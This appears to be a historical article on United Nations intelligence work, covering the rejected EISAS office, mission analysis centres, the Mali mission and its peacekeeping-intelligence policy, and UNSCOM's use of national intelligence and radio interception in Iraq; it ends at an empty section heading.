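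The committee agreed on a text in September 1997. It let the secretary-general accept lent staff for very specialised work that nobody at the UN could do, or as temporary help with a new or enlarged mandate, and told him to phase out the rest. According to a United Nations press release (1997), the European Union's delegate asked that the change not endanger UNSCOM. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), without a vote, and the lending states did not force one.

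The intelligence officers left in February 1999 with the other lent staff. Dorn calls the loss of the unit inadvertent, because the resolution covered lent staff in general. Civilians took over the unit and turned it into a resource centre that, according to Abilova and Novosseloff, mainly wrote papers that other departments had no time to write. The developing states had wanted the UN to pay for replacement posts open to all nationalities, but no money came for new analysts.

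### The Brahimi report and the "CIA for the UN"

In August 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi published a review of UN peace operations. It recommended creating an analysis office called the ECPS Information and Strategic Analysis Secretariat (EISAS). The office would serve the Executive Committee on Peace and Security (ECPS), a group of senior UN officials. It would build up knowledge about conflicts, propose long-term strategies and warn of new threats. Malan (2005), in *Intelligence in African Peace Operations*, notes that it would have reported jointly to the heads of the political and peacekeeping departments. Kofi Annan, by then secretary-general, supported the plan.

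*Finding the UN Way on Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (Martin-Brûlé, 2020) explains that EISAS would have combined existing UN units and their staff, so it would not have depended on officers lent by four powerful states. This dealt with the complaint about lent officers, but not with the wider fear that national agencies would infiltrate the office. Allegations that the CIA had spied in Iraq through UNSCOM had recently made that fear more credible. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, also feared that a UN report predicting unrest in their countries could become an excuse for military intervention. The proposal had little chance once it was nicknamed the "CIA for the UN". Delegates could not agree on what they were discussing, because some used "strategic intelligence" for what others called espionage. The Non-Aligned Movement blocked the plan, and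 the UN never created the office.

### The cost of not knowing

Inquiries into the Rwandan genocide and the Srebrenica massacre had already listed poor intelligence among the reasons for the UN's failures. Both cases are often cited in favour of an analysis office at headquarters, but they are awkward evidence because the UN already had one, the Information and Research Unit. Three of its four officers were in New York by the end of 1993, about four months before the genocide began, and all four were there before Srebrenica fell in July 1995. Dorn does not credit the unit with warning of either. An office that depends on what governments choose to share may learn nothing when they know little or prefer to keep quiet. Headquarters could also fail to act on what its own people sent, as it did with the Rwandan informant's warning.

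The UN's response to the bombing of its Baghdad offices on 19 August 2003 is stronger evidence. The attack killed Sérgio Vieira de Mello, the secretary-general's envoy, and many of his colleagues. An independent panel under Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, called for a threat assessment unit at headquarters with direct links to the field, and for a 24-hour operations centre. In 2005 the UN set up a Department of Safety and Security and planned to staff its threat assessment unit with eight to ten analysts. Member states had refused EISAS only a few years earlier, but they accepted analysts in New York who studied threats to UN staff.

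Peacekeepers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo faced a problem closer to arms inspection. In 2003 the Security Council banned arms supplies to militias in the east of the country and, in the same resolution, told the UN mission to monitor the ban, which it lacked the people and equipment to do. The Council then added a group of four outside experts, who could follow the trade into neighbouring countries but had only ten weeks for their first inquiry. In February 2005 militiamen killed nine Bangladeshi peacekeepers in an ambush. When asked soon afterwards who was training the militias, Margaret Carey of the peacekeeping department said, "I don't have that kind of intelligence". She knew that weapons were crossing the border, and Malan reports her saying that the mission needed air surveillance and listening equipment to monitor the ban better.

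### Joint mission analysis centres

In 2005 the UN began putting analysts inside its field missions. The first joint mission analysis centres (JMACs) served in Afghanistan, Darfur, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Liberia. In 2006 JMACs became a standard part of UN missions.

Malan describes the confusion that Joint Mission Analysis Centres (JMACs) were meant to end. Reports reached a mission's headquarters by fax, email and coded cable, often in several copies, and military observers' reports could be little more than travel diaries. In the Congo, anyone looking for an earlier incident had to scroll through the reports one by one. Military, political and humanitarian staff each formed their own view and gave the head of mission conflicting advice. A JMAC would bring soldiers, police and civilians together under a senior analyst. They would plan what the mission needed to find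 out, assign each question to somebody who could answer it, and enter the results in a shared database. Their assessments would go to the head of mission and other senior managers.

This was the intelligence cycle under another name, and member states accepted it. In Haiti, a JMAC supplied intelligence for operations against armed gangs, and in Darfur another helped the mission's leaders prevent some clashes. Dorn found that the quality of JMACs varied considerably, and some later quarrelled with their missions' military intelligence staff over roles and influence.

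Abilova and Novosseloff argue that the centres were accepted because analysis in the field protects peacekeepers, which makes it less political than analysis in New York. Geography also mattered, because a JMAC studied one country, where the Security Council had already sent a mission, while EISAS could have studied any member state.

### Which objections a new design could answer

The UN could reduce the risk of espionage by employing its own analysts, because they would not return to a national agency after their posting. Some risk would remain, since a government can secretly recruit a UN employee. The opposition to EISAS shows that employing analysts directly did little to reassure states once they had reason to think a major power had used a UN body to spy.

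Bias was easier to tackle. Rehbein, a US Air Force intelligence officer, writes in *Informing the Blue Helmets* (1996) that he began his research thinking the UN needed only the right computers and looser secrecy rules to benefit from American intelligence. He ended up doubting that the UN should usually accept it, mainly because peacekeepers have to stay impartial and American agencies work for American purposes. He advised the UN to try its other sources first. The JMACs did much of this, relying mainly on a mission's own staff. Dorn proposed that any future headquarters unit take information from more countries than the four that had staffed the old one.

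No design for a headquarters office overcame the objection to interference. An early-warning office has to study countries that are still at peace, and their governments are the most likely to object. The JMACs avoided this problem by working only where the UN already had a mission. A verification body could not do the same, because its inspectors would have to ask what every member might be hiding, including members that nobody had accused. In this respect it would resemble EISAS more than a JMAC.

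The argument about cost was really about who should pay and who would get the jobs. Lent officers seemed free, but Pakistan's delegate cited estimates that supporting the military ones cost the UN about $2.2 million a year. Permanent posts would have opened the work to every nationality, which the Group of 77 wanted, but would have raised the regular budget, which the United States opposed. ORCI had already shown that an office with neither lent officers nor money to hire its own could do little.

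### The Military Information Analysis Service and the Assessment Team

After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, European states sent troops to the UN force in Lebanon on condition that UN headquarters had a special staff to oversee the force. Most officers in this staff, called the Strategic Military Cell, came from Italy, France and Spain, the main European contributors, and some came from the permanent members of the Security Council. Critics thought the cell was too Western and too large for one mission.

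In 2008, with the cell due to close, a study led by the UN's Office of Military Affairs proposed a permanent successor to serve all missions, the Military Information Analysis Service. It would analyse the fighting around current missions and the threats to future ones. The General Assembly's advisory committee on budgets rejected the proposal as "excessively complicated" and said the comparison with national military headquarters was not relevant to the UN.

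Officials then proposed an Assessment Team in the same office. The Non-Aligned Movement found this name more acceptable, and member states approved the team. Accounts date it to 2008 or 2009. A senior UN official later said that its work did not differ much from what the rejected service would have done. Its products include intelligence summaries and an annual threat forecast, but it has no mandate for the kind of long-range strategic intelligence that members had resisted in EISAS. For military analysis, though, the softer name seems to have done more to win approval than any change in the work. The name also caused confusion. A later head of the team complained that people often assumed its job was to assess how well peacekeepers were performing.

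## Mali and the peacekeeping-intelligence policy, 2013 to the present

In January 2014 the UN mission in Mali, known by its French initials as MINUSMA, opened an intelligence unit far larger than any that member states had accepted in New York. Separatists and jihadist groups had seized the north of the country in 2012, and French and Malian troops had driven them from the main towns in early 2013. The peacekeepers who followed faced roadside bombs on their supply routes and mortar fire in their camps. Attackers killed 174 of them over the mission's ten years, according to UN Peacekeeping.

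### The fusion unit, 2014 to 2017

European states supplied most of the new unit, the All Sources Information Fusion Unit (ASIFU). The Netherlands sent reconnaissance troops with surveillance drones to Gao and provided many of the staff at the unit's headquarters in Bamako, the capital. Sweden sent a similar force to Timbuktu. Norway, Germany and others sent analysts.

The teams in the north took aerial photographs, intercepted communications, talked to local people and read public sources. Analysts in Bamako combined the results into reports for the mission's leaders. Many of the Europeans had learned their methods with NATO in Afghanistan, where intelligence staff studied clan rivalries, trade and smuggling as well as armed groups. These methods helped explain why a town was turning against the peacekeepers, but they were less useful to a convoy commander who needed to know whether there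 was a bomb on the next day's route. African contingents, which suffered most of the deaths, drove many of these routes.

The unit also had trouble sharing its intelligence. It used NATO procedures and a highly secure Dutch network called TITAAN-Red, which was not compatible with the UN's systems. Classified material on that network was hard to release to anyone outside NATO, which included most of the mission. MINUSMA already had a joint mission analysis centre (JMAC) and a military intelligence branch, and nobody had settled how ASIFU should divide the work with them or to whom it should report.

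Secrecy rules also limited what ASIFU could receive. Most colleagues outside the unit found it too closed, but it was still not secure enough for the governments that staffed it. Officials told Martin-Brûlé that although ASIFU handled sensitive information carefully, governments could not give it classified national material, such as their own analysis of drone photographs.

Some non-Western states came to see ASIFU as an exclusive club through which the West gathered intelligence on the Sahel for its own purposes. The suspicion was plausible because France was running its own military operation against jihadists in the region at the time. It also didn't depend on proof of misuse, since a Chadian officer could see that Dutch colleagues had access to reports about his area that he was not allowed to read. In 2017 the mission merged ASIFU into its military intelligence branch.

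### The first policy, 2017

The UN's experience in Mali persuaded its officials that missions needed common rules for intelligence. In 2015 an independent panel on peace operations found that the UN lacked an effective system for acquiring information in complex environments and acting on it. Jane Holl Lute, an American who had held senior UN posts, then studied intelligence in peacekeeping and recommended a policy in early 2016. That same year the General Assembly's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations, where states negotiate how missions should work, asked for a better system of "situational awareness".

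The policy used the word "intelligence", which the committee's phrase had left out. It defined peacekeeping intelligence as information that a mission gathered by "non-clandestine" means and put through an intelligence cycle, so that its leaders could make decisions and carry out the Security Council's mandate safely and effectively. It was the first UN policy to authorise intelligence under that name.

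Accounts disagree about when the UN adopted the peacekeeping-intelligence policy. Häggström (2020), in *Förenta Nationerna*, puts the adoption in July 2017 and credits Ban Ki-moon, but Ban had left office at the end of 2016. Martin-Brûlé cites the policy document with the date 2 May 2017, and headquarters sent it to all missions on 26 May. The May date is therefore much better supported.

Häggström reports sharp protests from UN staff and member states. Critics returned to the "clean hands" argument and wanted the UN to keep to neutral information-gathering. According to Martin-Brûlé, European governments pushed for the policy because their experience in Afghanistan had convinced them of the value of intelligence units that combined different kinds of expertise. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, which supplies most of the troops, suspected ulterior motives and feared the "NATO-ization"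 of peacekeeping. Several other troop contributors stayed largely silent, even though they had lost soldiers and had much to gain from better warnings.

By September 2017 the new secretary-general, António Guterres, could use the word "intelligence" in public. In the record of the UN Security Council's *8051st meeting* (2017), he lists better intelligence among the improvements that would let missions do a better job, eventually with fewer people. According to a United Nations summary, Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, raised the question at the same meeting of who controlled the information that peacekeeping intelligence units held. He objected less to the units themselves than to the possibility that their reports would reach other governments.

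A report on peacekeepers' deaths strengthened the case for intelligence later that year. Carlos Alberto dos Santos Cruz, a Brazilian general who had commanded UN troops in the Congo, wrote it after heavy losses there and in Mali. He found that missions have enough advanced equipment but "lack the basics", meaning informants, contact with the population and officers who can turn a warning into a simple order. Troops sometimes had the information but did not act on it. His criticism applied to ASIFU's weaknesses, and it also implied that the UN needed more human sources, the kind of intelligence that made its members most nervous.

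### How the UN reached agreement in 2019

Officials began revising the policy in the year they issued it. Martin-Brûlé describes two disagreements among member states, over what intelligence is and what missions should use it for. Some governments held that intelligence is by nature secret and obtainable only by clandestine means, so "non-clandestine intelligence" made no sense. Others regarded it as ordinary information that analysts had processed in a particular way. On its use, some states wanted missions to use intelligence only to keep UN personnel safe, while others wanted it to support a mission's entire Security Council mandate.

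The UN's departments disagreed too. The Office of Military Affairs thought mainly about soldiers, and the Police Division wanted the policy to fit its existing rules for police. The UN Operations and Crisis Centre, which had absorbed the Situation Centre in 2013, wanted to protect the JMACs from a political fight, because states already accepted them.

After two years of meetings, and with missions waiting for instructions, the officials in charge stopped looking for a definition. The revised policy, the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019), took effect on 1 May 2019. It gives a purpose, a procedure and seven principles, but does not define the term in its title. The hyphen in that term marks the UN's activity as different from what national agencies do. Some states then dropped their objections, since they no longer had to accept that the UN did "intelligence"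 in their sense of the word.

The 2019 revision added the hyphen to "peacekeeping-intelligence", continuing the habit of renaming that began with the Military Information Branch in the Congo, and also narrowed the purposes intelligence could serve. The 2017 definition had tied intelligence to the whole mandate, and some governments feared that this would let a mission collect political intelligence on its host. The 2019 text limits it to situational awareness, the safety of UN personnel and the protection of civilians. A mission whose mandate also includes supporting elections or watching for smuggled weapons can use intelligence for those tasks only if it connects them to one of these three purposes. "Situational awareness" is broad enough to make this possible in many cases, so the limit depends heavily on who interprets it.

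### The seven principles in practice

"Under rules" means that intelligence work must comply with the mission's mandate, the UN Charter and human rights law, including the right to privacy. Each mission must write a support plan that lists acceptable and unacceptable methods for its equipment. The principle also applies to sharing intelligence. Before a mission shares it with a host state's army, for instance, it must apply the UN's policy on support to outside security forces, which is meant to keep the UN from helping soldiers who commit abuses.

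The policy's "non-clandestine" principle did the most to reassure governments, but it is narrower than it sounds. It prohibits collection activities that are concealed "because they are illicit and/or are inconsistent with the legal framework" of peacekeeping. It allows secrecy for other reasons, so a mission may hide an informant's name, encrypt its files and decline to announce where its drones will fly. The policy does not settle whose law makes an activity illicit, or whether the host has to know about it. A host government could therefore describe any collection it had not approved as clandestine, and the UN could reply that it had broken none of its own rules.

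The line is harder to draw for UN police, who have sometimes acted as a territory's own police force or helped a host build one. Both jobs can involve undercover methods. Martin-Brûlé reports that UN police in Kosovo, Haiti and Timor-Leste used clandestine practices like those of national services. This made the police handbook by far the hardest of the policy's handbooks to write.

The policy's "Areas of application" section lists the three permitted purposes. The limits apply to headquarters as well as missions, so officials in New York may use peacekeeping intelligence only to plan and support peacekeeping operations. The policy therefore doesn't revive the plan for EISAS, the rejected analysis office that could have studied countries where the UN had no mission.

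The policy's provision on "Respect of State Sovereignty" is a single sentence, which requires respect for the sovereignty of neighbouring states as well as the host. The Congo branch's use of agents in surrounding countries would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. The policy has no procedure for deciding when a drone flight, a satellite picture or a conversation with an official infringes sovereignty.

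"Independence" requires missions to be "fully autonomous" from national intelligence systems, but they may accept intelligence that governments volunteer. A coordination team in New York receives this intelligence for headquarters, records it in a central register and passes it to the missions concerned. The UN owns whatever a contingent's drones or sensors collect and whatever commercial contractors collect for it. These rules respond to the complaints about ASIFU and the officers on loan in the 1990s. When a mission shares its own intelligence products with outsiders, it must get a written arrangement that lets it control how the recipients use them.

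These rules control documents better than they control what staff tell their own governments. Martin-Brûlé found that some posts were informally reserved for particular countries. In the Central African Republic the JMAC always had an American, a French and a Portuguese member, and in South Sudan British and Norwegian staff held key positions. Colleagues wondered what these staff were telling their embassies, and one official said that analysts were putting "less and less in written documents" as a result. If analysts leave their best information out of the reports, the mission loses it when they go home.

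The policy's principle of "accountability, capability and authority" makes the head of mission responsible for the mission's whole intelligence system and requires the people who run it to be competent. A committee with a civilian chair, preferably the mission's chief of staff, turns the leaders' questions into tasks for soldiers, police and analysts. The committee has no analysts of its own, which keeps it from becoming a rival intelligence office. The head of mission must also set up checks that the mission is obeying the policy. The policy calls for regular audits, but member states have no right to inspect a mission's intelligence work themselves, so a suspicious government largely has to rely on the UN's assurances.

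Under "Security and confidentiality", the policy tells staff to share intelligence within the mission by default and mark it confidential only in exceptional cases, but to give confidential products only to people who need them for their work. Each mission keeps a register of classified products and a chart of who may see them. It also has to send its intelligence products to the UN archives, which should prevent a repeat of what happened after the Congo, when the lessons stayed in files that nobody used. The policy bears a stamp releasing it for public distribution on 21 October 2022, more than three years after it took effect.

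### The rules on human sources

The non-clandestine principle was hardest to apply to informants, and the UN took another sixteen months to finish the rules for dealing with them. The drafters had to decide whether missions could pay sources and should have a budget for it. The guidelines were still unsigned in February 2020 and took effect on 1 September as the UN Department of Peace Operations' *Acquisition of Information from Human Sources for Peacekeeping-Intelligence (HPKI)* (2020).

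The guidelines divide contact with sources into four kinds. A soldier on patrol who chats with a shopkeeper is collecting information casually, which the guidelines do not count as intelligence work. An officer may seek out the shopkeeper to answer a question from the mission's leaders. The guidelines forbid the other two kinds, which are offering the shopkeeper something in return and approaching him under a false name or while pretending not to work for the UN.

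Staff may use human sources only after other methods have failed or proved inconclusive. At least two staff members must take part in every operation, which protects them and makes private arrangements harder. They may not pay sources, give presents to sources or their relatives, use children, or encourage anyone to break the law. They may not recruit employees of the host state unless the head of mission and the host state both agree in advance. Each source gets an alias, and the list linking aliases to real names stays on an encrypted drive that staff connect only to computers that are not on any network. Staff give every report separate grades for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information.

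The rule against tasking sources is almost impossible to apply consistently. Under the guidelines, sources "cannot be tasked to acquire information", but staff may ask them to acquire it, and the permitted method is described as one in which staff "direct the source to acquire the needed information". The distinction probably means that a source must remain free to refuse and must not become the UN's agent. A government that caught a villager counting army trucks for the UN would see little difference between asking and tasking.

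The revised policy's ban on payment responds to a gap in the earlier rules, which forbade missions to pay sources but didn't define payment. Units with spare money gave local contacts prepaid phone cards so that they could call. In poorer units, some analysts paid their work phone bills themselves to keep in touch with informants, so how much a unit knew depended partly on how much money it had. A complete ban is fairer and reduces the temptation to invent stories for money, but it also rules out some of what worked in the Congo.

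The rule against cultivating state employees as sources without their government's consent is a more serious restriction. In most missions it protects the relationship with a government that has invited the peacekeepers. But when the government's own army is the threat to civilians, soldiers and officials are often the best witnesses, and the mission needs that government's consent to cultivate them. An inspectorate with the same rule could not work with a state-employed engineer who wanted to report a secret facility.

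### What members gave and what they held back

The Special Committee has since reaffirmed the revised policy, and one UN official has said that every member state, including Russia, supports intelligence for the safety of personnel. This is a considerable achievement after the defeats at headquarters since 1987. Missions now have written limits and a standing team in New York. They can use the word "intelligence", which earlier missions had to avoid, and training courses can teach the subject openly.

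Governments may support the policy without agreeing on what intelligence means. Some think it means spying and others good analysis, and both can accept a policy that defines it as neither. The agreed limits are clearest on practices nobody wanted to use, such as false identities, and vaguest on sovereignty, where a dispute was most likely. The compromise also hinders the informant networks that Cruz recommended. The UN permits them only as a last resort and without pay, and its rules make them slow to build.

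The death rate among UN troops fell steadily over the ten years to 2020. Martin-Brûlé takes this as a sign that the UN may have become better at protecting its people, but most of the fall came before the first peacekeeping-intelligence policy, so the policy can explain little of it.

### Weak sharing and short training

Martin-Brûlé interviewed staff in Mali, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan between 2016 and 2019. Most of this period preceded the revised policy, so the interviews describe the conditions the policy had to change rather than its results. Staff complained that mission leaders seldom said what information they wanted. Analysts then chose their own subjects, and in one mission observers from different bases patrolled the same area separately while nobody visited other places.

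Most missions had two official databases, and almost every unit also kept an unofficial one because people did not trust the shared systems. Some people had private spreadsheets, which could be lost when they left. In some missions, analysts waited five days to two weeks for data. One mission had recorded a car crash and an accidental drowning under the heading for protecting civilians, and possibly as attacks on them.

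Units also competed to be first with news for their superiors. One analyst estimated that 90 per cent of intelligence work in a mission rested on personal relations, which had to be rebuilt whenever people left, as many soldiers did after six months or a year. Sharing was better in Mali's dangerous northern and central towns than in Bamako because, one official explained, people there were all under fire from the same shells. This suggests that the secrecy rules were less of a problem than the lack of a common reason to set office rivalries aside.

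Few staff had much preparation. The course for JMAC staff lasted six days, with a single lesson on peacekeeping-intelligence, and the military course lasted five to ten days. One instructor thought advanced analysts needed at least six to ten weeks. Senior leaders, who were supposed to direct the system, got no training in it. One official said that only one of five officers was trained in intelligence. That officer was a naval specialist in a landlocked country, would stay for six months and spoke none of the local languages.

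The UN opened a Peacekeeping-Intelligence Academy in 2023, with its main training site at Entebbe in Uganda, and now runs courses on human sources, open sources and early warning. This answers part of the criticism, but the academy's funding would not please the states that objected to officers on loan in the 1990s. According to UN Peacekeeping, the money comes from Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, not the UN's regular budget. Four of these countries had staff in ASIFU. Other countries, including Brazil, help to write and teach the courses. Donors who pay for training can influence what trainees learn to regard as normal practice, even if the donors never see a mission's reports.

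De Franco and Moe argue, partly from the case of Mali, that military priorities dominate UN intelligence. The way the UN carried out the policy gives their criticism some support. Working groups of member states spent two years on the military handbook, and some pushed for an approach close to NATO's. Force commanders took the few trained intelligence officers for their own staff before the civilian-led JMACs could get them. Police and civilians outside the JMACs had no course equivalent to the soldiers'. But the policy puts a civilian in charge of coordination, and UN officials added human rights rules to the military handbook after the states had finished their draft. The criticism is therefore more convincing about staffing and training than about the written rules.

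Later guidance covers individual methods. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Open-Source Peacekeeping-Intelligence (OPKI)* (2022) applies the seven principles to published material. The department's *Technical Peacekeeping-Intelligence (TPKI)* (2025), in force since 1 March 2025, covers examining captured or recovered weapons and equipment, mainly improvised bombs. Few governments would object to finding out who made a bomb that hit a patrol. The method closely resembles arms inspection, but the UN uses it to protect its own personnel rather than to catch a state in a violation.

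### Moura and the end of the Mali mission

Mali's government challenged the UN's right to gather information much more seriously in 2023. Between 27 and 31 March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters had carried out an operation in Moura, a village in central Mali. On 12 May 2023 the UN human rights office reported strong indications that they had killed more than 500 people, most by summary execution. The government maintained that its troops had killed only armed fighters. It had refused to let UN investigators into the village, so they relied on interviews with witnesses and survivors, forensic information and satellite images.

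The government responded the next day that the investigators had obtained satellite images of Moura without its permission or knowledge. It called this espionage and announced a criminal investigation. On 16 June its foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, asked the Security Council to withdraw MINUSMA without delay. The Council ended the mandate two weeks later, and the mission left by the end of the year.

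The accusation was legally weak. Satellites can photograph a country without its consent, anyone can buy the pictures, and Dorn had counted satellite imagery among the methods open to the UN. The peacekeeping-intelligence policy probably did not apply to the images either, because it covers only what a mission collects through its intelligence cycle, and human rights investigators are not among the core members of that system. But the government's complaint raised an issue the policy leaves unsettled, which is whether collection is clandestine when the host has not authorised it. Mali treated it as clandestine. Under the UN's definition, an activity is clandestine if somebody hid it because it was improper, and there was nothing improper about looking at Moura from space.

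Mali's quarrel with the UN mission, MINUSMA, began long before the Moura report, so the order of events does not show that the satellite images ended the mission. Officers had taken power in coups in 2020 and 2021 and brought in fighters from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company. When the Security Council renewed MINUSMA's mandate in June 2022, Mali said it would not guarantee human rights investigators freedom of movement. The next month it expelled the mission's spokesman and suspended troop rotations, and in August French troops left the country. In February 2023, three months before the Moura report, Mali expelled the head of the mission's human rights division. By then Britain, Germany, Sweden and Côte d'Ivoire had already decided to withdraw their troops from the mission.

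Diop gave the Council broader reasons than spying. He said the mission had failed to deal with the country's insecurity and had become part of the problem by making grave allegations that fuelled tensions between communities. Mali had wanted a force that would help it fight jihadists, but MINUSMA had no mandate for offensive counter-terrorism. The United States later accused Wagner of helping to engineer the mission's departure. Governments give such speeches to justify decisions as well as explain them, but Mali's conduct over the previous year fits Diop's account better than it fits a sudden alarm about satellites.

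The findings probably angered the government more than the method did. If the investigators had used witnesses alone, they would still have accused the army of a massacre, and a government that had already expelled one human rights official would have been unlikely to accept their report. The satellite images gave Mali a way to attack the investigators without discussing the dead. The images probably did not cause the break, but they may have hastened it, since a charge of espionage is hard to withdraw and makes ordinary cooperation look like weakness.

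Seven principles and two years of consultation gave the UN little protection once a host state wanted it to leave. Peacekeepers need the consent of the state they work in, so Mali could end the mission without persuading any other member that the UN had spied. The investigators had used satellites partly because Mali would not let them visit the village. If they had respected Mali's sovereignty in the way it demanded, the government under suspicion would have decided what evidence they could use.

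## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003: UNSCOM, spying and UNMOVIC

Unlike Mali, Iraq could not send the UN home when it disliked what investigators reported. In April 1991, weeks after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council's Resolution 687 ordered it to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors destroy them. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for this work and assigned the nuclear inspections to the IAEA. Until Iraq complied, no state could buy its oil.

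The plan for inspections in Iraq included intelligence from the start. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA when the inspections began, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), a British investigation of the 2003 war, that inspectors could go anywhere, ask to see anyone, check with Iraq's foreign suppliers and receive information from national intelligence agencies. Diplomats expected the job to be short because they thought the harsh sanctions on Iraq would make it declare everything.

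Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. It said it had no biological programme, and at first denied having a nuclear one. In 1991 Saddam Hussein also had many weapons destroyed in secret, which broke the resolution and left UNSCOM unable to confirm that they were gone. Its inspectors used a method called material balance, in which they started with what Iraq had once owned and subtracted what it had used in its war with Iran and what it had destroyed. Suppose Iraq had made 1,000 bombs, dropped 600 and could prove that it had destroyed 300. The other 100 might be hidden in a bunker, or destroyed and buried without a record, and the inspectors could not tell which from the calculation. Blix believed the Iraqis were good bookkeepers, so he treated such gaps as suspicious. He later conceded that the records were probably worse than he had thought.

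### Why UNSCOM turned to intelligence

Governments lent and paid most of UNSCOM's staff, some of whom came from intelligence services. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to help create an Information Assessment Unit. In an interview for Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, he called the name "Ekeus speak for an intelligence capability", after Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who was UNSCOM's first chairman. The unit began by storing and comparing photographs to help inspectors choose sites. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew, but the UN had nobody who could interpret the photographs. Ritter pointed out that professional photo interpreters work for governments, mostly in intelligence. TIME wrote in 1999 that UNSCOM had never had an intelligence section, which is true only if a unit of analysts doesn't count as one.

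This reliance on intelligence did not trouble the Security Council at first. In September 1991 a team led by David Kay, an American, found plans for a nuclear weapon in a Baghdad building. Iraqi forces held the team in the car park for four days because it refused to hand over its photographs. Kay recalled in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that Cuba and Yemen were the first two states to support him when he briefed the Council afterwards. Neither was generally friendly to the United States. Kay also said he doubted he would have found anything without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

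The Council's support soon weakened. In July 1992 UNSCOM had what Ritter considered very good intelligence that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in its agriculture ministry. Iraq refused to let the inspectors in, and they waited outside while crowds threw vegetables and a man tried to stab one of them through a car window. By Ritter's account the Council did nothing, and the team withdrew. Inspectors entered weeks later and found empty rooms. UNSCOM had known where to look, but only the Council could have made Iraq admit the inspectors in time.

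The inspectors were also running out of leads. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) noted that their success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph. UNSCOM asked governments for more intelligence. In *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999), Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, said that about 40 states had helped, including Russia and France.

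Israel's help was among the most valuable UNSCOM received and among the most politically dangerous. From July 1995 Ritter took U-2 film to Israel, with American permission, and Israeli analysts added what they knew about who worked in a building or what had gone in and out. In return, Israel got to see American photographs. Later that year an Israeli tip led UNSCOM's divers to dozens of Russian-made missile gyroscopes in the Tigris. Ritter says that UNSCOM would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995 without Israel. He ran the arrangement and had reason to praise it, but the gyroscopes show that at least some of Israel's information was good. UNSCOM and Israel kept their cooperation secret because Iraq could have used it to turn other Arab states against the inspectors.

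UNSCOM's greatest discovery was the biological weapons programme. Inspectors had long been suspicious, partly because they had visited buildings with fresh paint. They also learned that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food on which bacteria multiply, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons. Frontline gives Kamel most of the credit, while Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, credits UNSCOM. The dates suggest that UNSCOM established the programme's existence and the defection revealed how far it had gone. Inspectors later blew up Al Hakam, the main factory, and buried 17 tons of growth medium. But Iraq had kept the programme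 secret for four years from inspectors who had a U-2 and the help of several intelligence services.

### Listening to Saddam's bodyguards

After Kamel defected, UNSCOM concentrated on how Iraq hid its weapons. Kamel said that the Special Security Organisation, which protected Saddam, was also in charge of hiding them, so UNSCOM could hardly investigate the concealment without learning about Saddam's security.

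In 1996 Ekeus approved "special collection missions", as UNSCOM called them. Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and digital recorders, which Ritter had obtained from Israel, and recorded the security forces' coded radio traffic. The *Washington Post* described the operation on 8 January 1999, in an article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. The inspectors combined the eavesdropping with a tactic called "shake the tree", in which a team arrived at a sensitive site without warning, a U-2 photographed any trucks that left, and other inspectors listened to the radio traffic. Some messages warned weapons facilities that inspectors were coming or told staff to hide material. Decoding took too long to help the team at the site, but UNSCOM learned from the messages how the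 concealment worked.

Ekeus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking weapons could also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. They had some notice of the problem, then, two years before newspapers reported it, though it is unclear whether he described the scanners.

In March 1998 the United States took over the interception. UNSCOM had decided carrying the equipment was too dangerous, and American officers who entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team installed automatic devices hidden in ordinary objects. These sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. TIME adds that the British were tired of working through thousands of hours of recordings, 99 per cent of them useless. Ritter says instead that the United States pushed Britain and Israel out to control the results.

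UNSCOM lost much of its control over the intelligence collected. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see them. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM could not check this, and some of its officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to inspect raw material at NSA headquarters. Butler told Scoblic that he had reduced UNSCOM's use of states' intelligence in 1998. That may be true of the number of operations, but the Americans now had full control of the most sensitive one.

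The interception did not lead UNSCOM to hidden weapons. According to Blix's 2003 briefing, Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that UNSCOM destroyed, and the destruction of missiles and chemical weapons was largely over by the end of 1993. After that, UNSCOM destroyed mainly production equipment and buildings. Because little was left to find, the intercepts are a poor test of what interception could achieve against a state with a large hidden arsenal. They did show that Iraq was concealing something, and inspectors naturally assumed that it was weapons.

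An inspection in September 1997 shows how this assumption could mislead. Diane Seaman, an UNSCOM biologist, surprised two men with briefcases at a food laboratory. The papers inside had the letterhead of the Special Security Organisation and mentioned *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium that Iraq had worked on as a weapon. Ritter took this as evidence of a current weapons programme. But the bacterium is also a common cause of food poisoning, and the organisation protected the president, so it had good reason to test his food. That night a convoy of 14 UNSCOM vehicles drove towards the organisation's offices in the presidential quarter, where a guard pointed a loaded gun at the inspectors.

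### The disclosures of 1999

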